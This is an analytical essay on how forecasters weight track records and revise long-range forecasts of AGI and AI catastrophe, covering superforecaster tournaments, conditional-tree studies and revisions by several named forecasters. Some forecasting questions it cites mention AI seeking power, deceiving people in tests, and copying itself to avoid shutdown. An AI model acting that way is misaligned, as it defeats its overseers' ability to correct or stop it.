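The argument is still plausible, and it matters more for forecasts of catastrophe than for AGI dates. Predicting benchmarks well is little evidence that someone can predict how governments, companies and the public will respond to powerful AI.

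Besides the scarcity of feedback and the habit of expecting little change, Sempere has other reasons to doubt that superforecasters' skill carries over to long-range AI questions. Sempere suggests that forecasters have adapted to a period of comparatively slow technological change, much as startups adapted to low interest rates. Metaculus has also rewarded people for answering many questions, so they spend little time on each. And careful updating can't help if the forecaster never considers the right hypothesis. Sempere notes that observers generally failed to foresee the rise of large language models, including an institute that specialised in AI risk.

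Groups with good records on short-range questions have also reached very different conclusions about AI. Samotsvety thought AGI by 2030 was far more likely than the tournament's superforecasters did, though the two groups defined AGI differently. As long as both groups have strong general records, we can't use those records to decide which to believe.

Sempere doesn't think forecasters should therefore give up on numbers, because writing scenarios instead could be worse. It may give people no way to notice that all their ideas are wrong. Sempere also cites a review of futurists by Dan Luu, who found that the relatively accurate ones knew their subjects in depth and learned from their mistakes. Those who applied a few big ideas to everything generally did badly, whether or not the ideas were correct. Luu's findings and the nuclear specialists' results both suggest that a good record in AI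 matters more than a good record in general.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people. In Metaculus's contests, the team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. Wilson reports that the latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports a similar result from another test, ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on that test.

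De Neufville, a forecaster, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He thinks this was probably true at the time, but he had also suspected that language models were poorly suited to the task. According to Astral Codex Ten, people who extended the trend had expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In this case, extending the trend was a better guide than a skilled forecaster's reasons for doubting it.

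A forecaster's record on elections and wars seems to be a poor guide to whether they will be right about AI. According to Alexander, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters have. The AI forecasters' errors may not be independent of people's, but the mistake is hard to blame on a lack of general forecasting skill when the most skilled forecasters, human and AI, have made it.

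### How much weight a good record earns

Forecasters with a good general record should get a little extra weight on long-range AI questions. When forecasters' errors are independent, the best way to combine their forecasts is to weight each person by 1 divided by their expected squared error. Tetlock and colleagues cite gains in accuracy of 25–40% from selecting superforecasters for short-range questions. If all of that advantage carried over to forecasts decades ahead, a superforecaster should get roughly 1.3 to 1.7 times the weight of an ordinary forecaster. If a third of it carried over, the ratio would be about 1.1. Both estimates may be somewhat low, because part of every Brier score comes from chance that no forecaster can avoid.

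A forecaster's record on AI questions should carry more weight. On each of the tournament's four AI questions, the experts gave between two and four times as much probability to the result as the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts by 65 to 1. If forecasting errors on the four questions have a correlation of 0.6, the questions count as only 1.4 independent results, and the ratio falls to a little over 4 to 1. Some of the experts' advantage may have come from hearing about Minerva in time, which would not help them forecast AGI. About 2 to 1 therefore seems more reasonable for an AGI date, though the exact discount is a matter of judgement.

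The tournament's question about AGI by 2030 shows how much these weights matter. Superforecasters gave it a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

| Weights | Combined chance of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Equal | 5.0% |
| Superforecasters count 1.5 times as much, for their general record | 4.2% |
| Experts count twice as much, for their AI record | 6.3% |
| Experts count four times as much | 7.4% |

Quadrupling the experts' weight raises the combined forecast by less than two and a half percentage points, while the two groups are eight points apart. For forecasts of catastrophe, the weights should be closer to equal, because benchmark results are weak evidence of how governments and companies will handle powerful AI.

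The AGI question will join the record when it resolves in 2030. If AGI, as the question defines it, has arrived by then, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If it hasn't, the result will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1, because both groups thought this outcome was likely.

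## Asking in advance what a milestone would change

Forecasters can decide in advance how much a milestone should count by writing down what their long-range forecast would be if AI reached it by a certain date, and what it would be otherwise. Christiano's plan for updating on olympiad gold was a conditional forecast of this kind.

By conservation of expected evidence, the two answers, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance by some date, gives a milestone a 10% chance, and would move to 38% if the milestone happened. If it doesn't happen, the forecast must fall to

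(0.20 − 0.10 × 0.38) / 0.90 = 0.18.

A forecaster who would rather stay at 20% in that case has to raise the present forecast to 21.8%.

### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for near-term questions whose answers would most help forecasters judge whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking each person for events that were at least 10% likely by dates such as 2030 or 2050 and that would greatly change that person's forecast. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a probability on each branch and an updated extinction forecast at the end.

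The team turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and later about 20 minutes on each of 13 that the team selected. They also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts who were worried about AI answered random subsets, so each question has only four to six expert answers. The average forecast for extinction was 0.25% among the superforecasters and 17% among the experts.

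To compare questions, the team calculated how much a forecaster should expect to learn from the answer. If *p* is the forecast before the answer and *q* the forecast after it, the amount learned is

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

This is how much the forecaster, now believing *q*, expects to gain on the logarithmic score by switching from *p*. The value of information is the average of this gain over the two possible answers, yes and no, weighted by their probabilities. The team then divided that value by −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), the value of learning whether extinction will happen. An informativeness of 100% would mean that knowing the near-term answer is enough to know whether extinction will happen.

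The milestone in the opening example would nearly double the forecast, but its informativeness is only 1.9% because it probably won't happen. If it were 50% likely and would still move the forecast to 38%, the forecast if it didn't happen would have to be 2%, and the informativeness would be 24%.

The table shows some of the results. A dash means the group did not rate the question or the report gives no figure.

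| Question | Superforecasters' probability | Informativeness to superforecasters | Informativeness to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response barely reduces the risk of a repeat, by 2050 | 6% | 6.3% | – |
| AI shuts many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs, by 2030 | 16% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 33% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
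| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power, by 2050 | 38% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| AI spending is very high, experts think AI is hard to make safe, and politicians pay little attention, by 2070 | 38% | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AGI exists that experts trust to have the goals its developers intended, by 2070 | 34% | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| AI passes a demanding Turing test, by 2030 (platform question) | 43% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
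| AI outscores graduate students on an expert-designed exam, by 2040 (platform question) | 53% | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| AI reads a novel and reliably answers questions about it, by 2030 (platform question) | – | 0.05% | – |
| A language model beats a top chess grandmaster, by 2028 (platform question) | – | 0.00% | – |

The superforecasters learned most from questions about actual harm, and the experts from questions about whether people can make AI safe. With so few participants, none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

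Nine of the 13 questions from the interviews scored higher with the superforecasters than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platform (p = 0.025). The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the team picked most of the 13 for doing well in the one-minute round and picked the platform questions for their popularity. But scores in the one-minute round predicted the later scores poorly, so this selection may not have given the interview questions much advantage.

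### Where benchmark milestones ranked

The superforecasters saw ordinary AI milestones as almost no evidence about extinction. Even passing the 2040 exam, which is close to a test for AGI, would not have changed their forecasts on average. An event with a 53% chance could have raised them by a factor of up to 1.9. The experts found the exam more informative, though only four of them rated it. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their extinction forecast when they supposed that AGI would arrive by 2070.

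The superforecasters did not rate a question about olympiad gold. But when McCaslin and colleagues looked at the five most popular questions on Metaculus in July 2024, they thought the olympiad question was the only one interesting mainly as a sign of something more important.

All these scores concern forecasts of extinction. A milestone can be useless for those and still be good evidence about when AGI will arrive, but nobody in the study rated the questions on how useful they are for forecasting that date.

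The revenue question came closest to both measuring AI's speed and mattering to the superforecasters. On average, they planned to multiply their extinction forecast by 2.5 if revenue kept doubling every two years. AI companies' revenue has so far grown much faster than that, but the question can't resolve yes until 2030, because one slow period before then would make the answer no. The question about AI shutting people out of services, by contrast, could resolve yes at any time.

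The main test will come in 2030, when many of the near-term questions resolve. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants for new extinction forecasts then, to see whether they changed their minds as they said they would. At least one of the 75 questions resolves sooner, in 2026. It covers, among other things, whether AI has written published review articles and commercial apps on its own, but it was not one of the 13 in the detailed survey.

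### Several milestones at once

Forecasters can't simply multiply together their planned updates for single milestones. Seven of the superforecasters also gave extinction forecasts for all 16 combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions, about mass deaths, exclusion from services, power-seeking and dangerous pathogens. Their forecast would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four resolved yes, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did.

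Individually, the same four events had average multipliers of 23, 13, 2.4 and 1.9. Their product is about 1,400, which would push a 0.25% forecast far above 100%. A few extreme answers inflated those averages, but most of the gap probably arises because the events overlap. For example, AI is more likely to have sought power if it has killed a million people. Asking about combinations makes forecasters account for this overlap, but it requires many more questions, since ten milestones would have 1,024 combinations.

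### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find questions whose answers would change their minds. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 were worried specialists whom Open Philanthropy staff and the effective altruism community had recommended. Participants read, debated online and held video calls for eight weeks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

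The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Arguments from the sceptics may explain little of that drop. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the attention that AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out.

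One of the best near-term questions was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, all without human help. Such a finding would worry both groups more. Ezra Karger, who helped run the project, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. If it did not happen, their forecast would fall only to 0.09%, by the averaging rule.

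The worried group would also have learned a lot from whether two major powers went to war, perhaps because a war could set off a race to build AI. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects didn't seem likely to change minds much in either group. These findings don't independently support the conditional trees results, because all eight superforecasters who rated those questions had also taken part in the collaboration.

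The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that even the METR question could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. That figure averages over both possible answers, so it is a poor guide to what a forecaster should do once the answer is known. The sceptics expected to learn little from the question because they thought a yes was very unlikely, but a yes would still multiply their forecast by ten.

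Most of the disagreement was about what happens after AI becomes powerful. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. An early benchmark result could persuade both groups that AGI is close but leave most of that gap in place.

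### Why debate moved so few people

Participants in the 2022 tournament had already debated for four months and could earn money for sharing their best arguments, but Karger and colleagues found that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views. The researchers suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when their forecasts can't be checked for decades. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

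People are sometimes easier to persuade. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers about similar projects on scientific disputes. In about 34% of the answers, researchers reported a change of belief, in 24% they reported none, and in 41% they said it was complicated. Participants in those projects usually ran a study together, so they had new data to react to. The AI debaters mostly had arguments, many of which they had probably heard before, and a forecaster who has already weighed an argument has no reason to change a forecast on hearing it again.

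A milestone is new evidence, so it might change the mind of someone whom debate has not moved. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they expected to change their minds if AI demonstrated dangerous abilities. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would become more or less worried. Updating on peers' views is reasonable if the peers have noticed something new, but a forecaster who updates on a milestone and then again on colleagues' reactions to it may be counting the same evidence twice.

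### How far to trust a planned update

People may not know how they would react to a milestone. In the conditional trees study, the superforecasters rated most questions twice, two months apart. For questions resolving by 2030, the correlation between the two sets of informativeness scores was 0.03. They all gave the revenue question a zero in the one-minute first round, but it later ranked second among the near-term questions. Some questions had been reworded, and scores should improve with 20 minutes of thought instead of one. Still, a plan that someone makes in a minute is evidently of little use. Scores for questions about 2050 and later were much more stable, though this may be largely because one question got a very high score in both rounds.

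Small probabilities make the problem worse. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI would shut many people out of services by 2030, and planned to raise their extinction forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it did. For that person, the question's informativeness was 25%, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. If they had planned to raise the forecast to only 1%, the score would have been 0.9%. Few people can reliably distinguish a 1% chance of extinction from a 10% chance in a hypothetical future.

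Many participants also gave inconsistent probabilities. For example, someone who gave an event a 1% chance might give a milestone a 50% chance and say that reaching it would raise the forecast for the event to 3%. Those numbers imply a 1.5% chance that both happen, which is more than the event's total of 1%, so the forecast without the milestone would have to be negative. The survey software flagged such answers and prompted people to revise them, which made the answers consistent but didn't show which number was wrong.

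A condition can also come true in a way the forecaster didn't have in mind. One question in the conditional trees study was meant to describe an AI system that deceives people and causes a costly incident. But its detailed rules only require a leading company to report that one of its best systems behaved deceptively, which could happen in a routine safety test. The superforecasters planned to roughly triple their extinction forecast if that question resolved yes, and few would want to do so because of a laboratory test. The METR question has a similar weakness. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether "avoiding being deactivated" meant renting servers from several cloud companies or breaking into secure computing centres, which would be much harder.

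Larger crowds might average out some of these errors, but few people have answered such questions. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction, four of the study's events, and extinction given each event. At one point, only 12 people had answered Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* and only 16 had answered *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*

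AI forecasters could answer thousands of conditional questions cheaply, including every combination of ten milestones. But in November 2026, Alexander reported that the institute had tested them about a year earlier and found they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what was being asked. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

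### What a rough plan is good for

Forecasters who write down in advance how much a milestone would change their forecast, even roughly, will find it harder to reinterpret the milestone afterwards to suit their views. Without such a plan, once AI has won olympiad gold, a sceptic can easily conclude that contest mathematics was never relevant to AGI, and an enthusiast that it was always the decisive test.

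A vague estimate can still be useful. Suppose the forecaster in the opening example can't commit to 38% and says only that the probability of AGI given the milestone is between 30% and 45%. The probability without the milestone must then be between 17.2% and 18.9%. This second range is narrower because the milestone is unlikely, so the forecaster still has a precise plan for the case where it doesn't arrive.

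Forecasters can also prepare for some surprises by writing more than one version of the condition, as Christiano did for a gold medal won without solving the hardest problems. If a milestone arrives in a way that no version covers, the forecaster should depart from the plan and explain why. For example, a forecaster who planned to move to 30–45% but stays at 20% might say that the exam was unusually easy, which others can check.

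## How forecasters have revised their long-range forecasts

Few forecasters have written down in advance how a milestone would change their forecasts, so we usually have to judge their revisions afterwards. Some patterns of revision suggest bad reasoning regardless of when AGI arrives.

### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

Forecasters can sometimes predict the direction of their next revision without violating conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a current forecast should equal the average of the possible future forecasts, weighted by their probability. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) explains why, though people often take the rule to forbid such predictions. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result, should expect to become more confident. Their forecast still follows the rule because a 1% chance of falling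 by 99 points balances the 99% chance of rising by one.

Some revisions are even predictably in the wrong direction. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a passenger in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downriver. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the passenger's chance of dying is 8%. Most likely there will be no sign and the chance of dying will rise to 10%, although the passenger will probably survive. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks AGI is likely and catastrophe unlikely can expect to become slightly more worried as AGI gets closer.

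There is a limit to how much more worried forecasters can expect to become. The chance that a forecast will ever become *x* times as high can't be more than 1/*x*. Someone who agreed with the 2022 superforecasters that the risk of extinction was 0.38% should have been at least 90% sure that their estimate would never rise tenfold, to 3.8%.

In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. He had also given a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then, so his 5% implied a risk of only about 8% if it did. When he imagined facing such systems, he expected to be more afraid than an 8% risk would warrant. He could have found this mistake in 2021 without any new evidence. He advises people in this position to admit the error rather than hold the new estimate down to match the old one.

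### Measuring how much a forecast moves

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the same principle into a test. They measure the movement of a forecast by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

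E[∑ (*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)²] = E[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − *p*ₑ(1 − *p*ₑ)],

where *p*₀ is the starting forecast and *p*ₑ the final one.

Suppose we toss two coins and forecast the chance of two heads.

| Result | Forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, then either | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

Suppose someone forecasts whether two fair coin flips will both land heads, starting at a probability of 0.25. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. If the first flip is tails, the forecast drops to 0, and movement is 0.0625. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, and movement is 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75. Forecasters who keep changing their minds without getting closer to an answer will exceed this average.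 When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than there should have been. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others.

The test can detect when one person's forecasts move far too much, but not when they move too little. Suppose a politician will win an election unless they make a gaffe, and has a 50% chance of getting through the next 100 days without one. If no gaffe comes, a rational forecast rises from 50% to 100% in a hundred tiny steps. The total movement is only about 0.003, compared with an expected 0.25. The forecast is still rational, because in the other half of cases it would have dropped to zero.

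Someone who has raised their forecast for AGI every year for a decade may be in the same position. If they thought progress might stall at any time, each year without a stall was a reason to raise it slightly. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* makes this argument about people who grow steadily more worried about AI and are told to jump to wherever the trend is heading. A reader of that post added that a steady trend can also come from counting the same evidence repeatedly, in which case the forecaster should lower their forecast.

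It is harder to test whether a forecaster is revising rationally when they forecast dates rather than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could be likely for a rational forecaster if we don't know how uncertain the forecaster was. Medians can also drift predictably. Someone who gives AGI a 6.7% chance of arriving each year always has a median about ten years away, so they have to move it a year later every year that AGI doesn't arrive.

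### Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median date of about 2061 for machines that outperform people at every task. In 2022 the median was 2060, only a year earlier, although GPT-3 had come out between the two surveys. By 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it had moved 13 years earlier to 2047, as Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report.

The median for full automation of labour also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116. This shift was much larger in years than the other, but the waits shrank by similar proportions, from 38 years to 24 for the first question and from 142 to 93 for full automation. A forecaster who simply concluded that AI was progressing about 50% faster than expected would have made similar revisions. The two medians were still 69 years apart, more than the size of either revision.

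Each survey drew mostly on different people, so the medians don't measure how individuals changed their minds. But the 2022 respondents had given future dates for several things AI could already do, so some of the 13-year shift was probably late recognition of older progress. That would mean researchers had reacted too little before ChatGPT. We can't tell whether they reacted too much afterward.

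### The LEAP panel's repeated question

LEAP has a better design because it can survey the same people again. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, respondents forecast how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose by 0.20 levels, to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, to 7.89. The public's mean rose by only 0.07.

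Individual forecasts changed much more than these averages. About 15% of participants went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one, so the average squared change was at least 0.26 per person. For a forecast of a quantity, the expected squared change should equal the expected fall in variance. The experts' combined forecast in 2026 had a variance of about 1.3, assuming that nearly everything below level 8 was on levels 6 and 7. The participants therefore changed their forecasts as if they had resolved about a fifth of their uncertainty in nine months, with 14 years still to go.

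A year of dramatic news could justify that much movement, but it's hard to see why the same news would lead 11% of people to lower their forecasts sharply. Some of them probably just answered the question afresh and gave a different number. Such noise mostly cancels out in the averages, so the small rise in the group means is better evidence of how the panel reacted than any one person's change.

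The panel's AGI dates come from a single round, so they don't directly show a revision. The panel's superforecasters thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive this century. Assuming it does, their median date was 2047, three years before the experts'. Together, these figures imply at least a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, compared with the 20.5% that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament. The people and the definitions differ, but the difference in probability is about as large as one strong update on olympiad gold would have produced.

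The near-term forecasts are easier to fault. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. That implies a doubling about every seven months. Time horizons had grown at that pace until mid-2024, but since then they had been doubling about every four months, at least at 50% success. At the faster pace, 1.5 hours would become more than six by December. METR's measurement of 3.1 hours came before the survey closed.

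The experts also seem to have expected a slowdown after 2026. Even if time horizons doubled only every seven months, they would grow from 3.4 hours to eight by about autumn 2027, but the experts' median forecast for eight hours was 2030. They had become more confident that AI would transform society by 2040, but they still expected progress over the next few years to follow an outdated pace or a slower one. This is good evidence that they under-reacted, because anyone could look up the faster trend.

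### Longer after GPT-5, shorter after Christmas

A forecaster can see AI progress speed up and still be right to expect AGI later. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research did this in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability of AI fully automating AI research by the start of 2029 to about 15%, from 25% at the start of the year. He also lowered his probability for 2033 from 50% to 45%.

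By his figures, time horizons had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. But he had thought it quite plausible that AI would already be completing eight-hour tasks half the time, after companies spent far more on reinforcement learning, and it was not. A burst of very fast progress had been one of the main routes to automation by 2029, so its absence lowered the probability for that date much more than for the later one. One reader asked whether he was giving too much weight to a single model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run.

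In 2026 Greenblatt raised his 2029 forecast to just under 30%, more than reversing his earlier cut from 25% to 15%. The movement test doesn't show that he overreacted to the news. The squared changes in his forecast add up to about 0.03, roughly a sixth of the movement we should expect before the question resolves.

Other people's views swung further. In January 2026 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, explained why experts' AGI dates had been getting later, but by the time he published, opinion had already shifted back toward earlier dates. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and said it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying new ones, Karpathy compared their effect on programming to a magnitude-9 earthquake.

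Measured AI progress was much steadier than opinion about it. Wiblin points to an Epoch AI index of about 40 benchmarks, which had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than before. GPT-5 was on that trend, though the public saw it as a flop. If the index measures progress well, many people overreacted to a disappointing launch and then had to reverse their views.

But steady progress can make AI suddenly useful. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 13% of such projects, and one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes 61%. A forecaster who was unsure when AI would become useful in this way learned something in December 2025, even though the benchmark results were unsurprising.

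By July, Wiblin had moved his AGI forecast about a year earlier. He sorted the evidence by whether it had surprised him. Useful agents, AI companies' revenue and Anthropic's reports that AI was speeding up the company's research all pointed to an earlier date. The growth of time horizons, however impressive, didn't count because he had expected it. AI's continued trouble with messy jobs, such as running a shop, pointed to a later date.

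He also withdrew his January argument that more than half of AI's recent gains might come from models using more computing power on each question, which would eventually make them more expensive than people. A Redwood Research analysis then found that on METR's tasks the models' cost had stayed at about 3% of a human's. Some of his one-year revision therefore corrected a mistake rather than responding to faster progress.

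Wiblin did not change his forecast date for AGI after OpenAI's model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture that May, because he already assumed AI would become superhuman at mathematics. He also remarked that a hoped-for renaissance in AI mathematics hadn't come, but it came within three months. His reason for not updating still holds for the AGI date, although he misjudged the timing in mathematics.

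He also quotes Paul Christiano, who wrote in March that transformative AI within one to four years was consistent with existing trends. In 2022, Christiano had planned to raise his probability for 2040 to no more than about 40% if AI won olympiad gold. His March statement doesn't give a probability, so we can't tell how far he has gone beyond that plan, but he no longer saw strong quantitative signs that transformative AI was far off.

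### Cotra's revision after seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon at 50% success that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by year-end. She raised that to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance that the figure would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40.

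In February, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On 5 March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecast already looked much too low and her new guess was over 100 hours. If the January forecast followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it gave about a 1% chance of passing 100 hours. By the 1/*x* rule, she should have expected at most a 2% chance of ever raising that probability to 50%.

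The February reading on its own was too imprecise to justify that change. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. If time horizons doubled every four months for the rest of the year, those limits would grow to roughly 30 and 370 hours. The central estimate would reach 68 hours, so a guess above 100 hours required faster doubling, about every 3.3 months.

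Cotra had other evidence, though. Of the 19 tasks in METR's collection that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. Agents had also completed some precisely specified software projects that would take people weeks or months. She was probably right to abandon the 24-hour figure, but the evidence for one as high as 100 hours was weak.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported in November that public models reached up to 27 hours. That is almost exactly Cotra's January forecast, but METR used new, harder tasks. Her revised guess was about the kind of tasks in the old collection, and she had warned that METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to test it. A model that manages 27 hours on the new tasks might manage 100 on the old ones. Without a model scored on both, we can't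 tell from the 27-hour result which of her forecasts was better.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasons each time it revises its forecasts. In late 2025 it moved its dates later, then through 2026 it moved them earlier. The table shows two members' median dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

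| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April change. New models had kept to the fast trend, and METR's revised task collection showed a faster trend than the old one. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

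If the doubling time held steady at four months, the lower requirement alone would bring his date forward by about six months, over a third of the total change. That part of the change is suspect because the same model's score had already gone into the trend, so he may have counted one impressive result twice.

In August the group said its dates had become only slightly earlier. It had added two forecasting methods, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the gain over their unaided speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The methods gave similar dates, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*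 treats as somewhat encouraging. But they weren't fully independent, because Kokotajlo had chosen five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

A shift in a forecaster's median means little unless readers also know the spread of the forecast. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Moving the median by five or six months is therefore a noticeable revision for Kokotajlo but a very small one for Lifland.

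The November revision was much larger, and its main cause was an estimate by METR rather than a benchmark. METR put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that speedup by November. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

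If the estimate is right, a big revision makes sense, because faster research brings later milestones closer. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Because the estimate is that uncertain, a forecaster should make only part of that revision.

To see how far the estimate should move, suppose the model's median for the speed-up due to AI was 1.2, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. Suppose too that METR's range was an 80% interval, which makes the part due to AI about 1.2 to 2.5, and that both estimates follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale. Weighting each by its precision gives a combined estimate of about 1.3. Doubling the model's spread, because a surprise this large suggests the model was overconfident, raises the combined estimate to 1.5.

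When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure, its median date for replacing the best researchers was February 2027, three months away. This probably gives too much weight to one uncertain number. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but several of those also relied on Anthropic's data or its employees' reports, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They hadn't worked out why the model failed, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

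Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The report came nine days after the AI Futures Project's update. If both groups were reacting to the same signs that AI was speeding up research, Sentinel's move adds little evidence beyond the first update.

### Weak signals, strong signals

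People may react too much to some AI news and too little to the rest. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. The AI cases fit this fairly well. One underwhelming launch shifted opinion a lot in 2025, while the LEAP experts had nearly two years of evidence of faster growth in time horizons and still forecast the old pace. But these are only a few cases, and it is easy to find a pattern in them afterwards.

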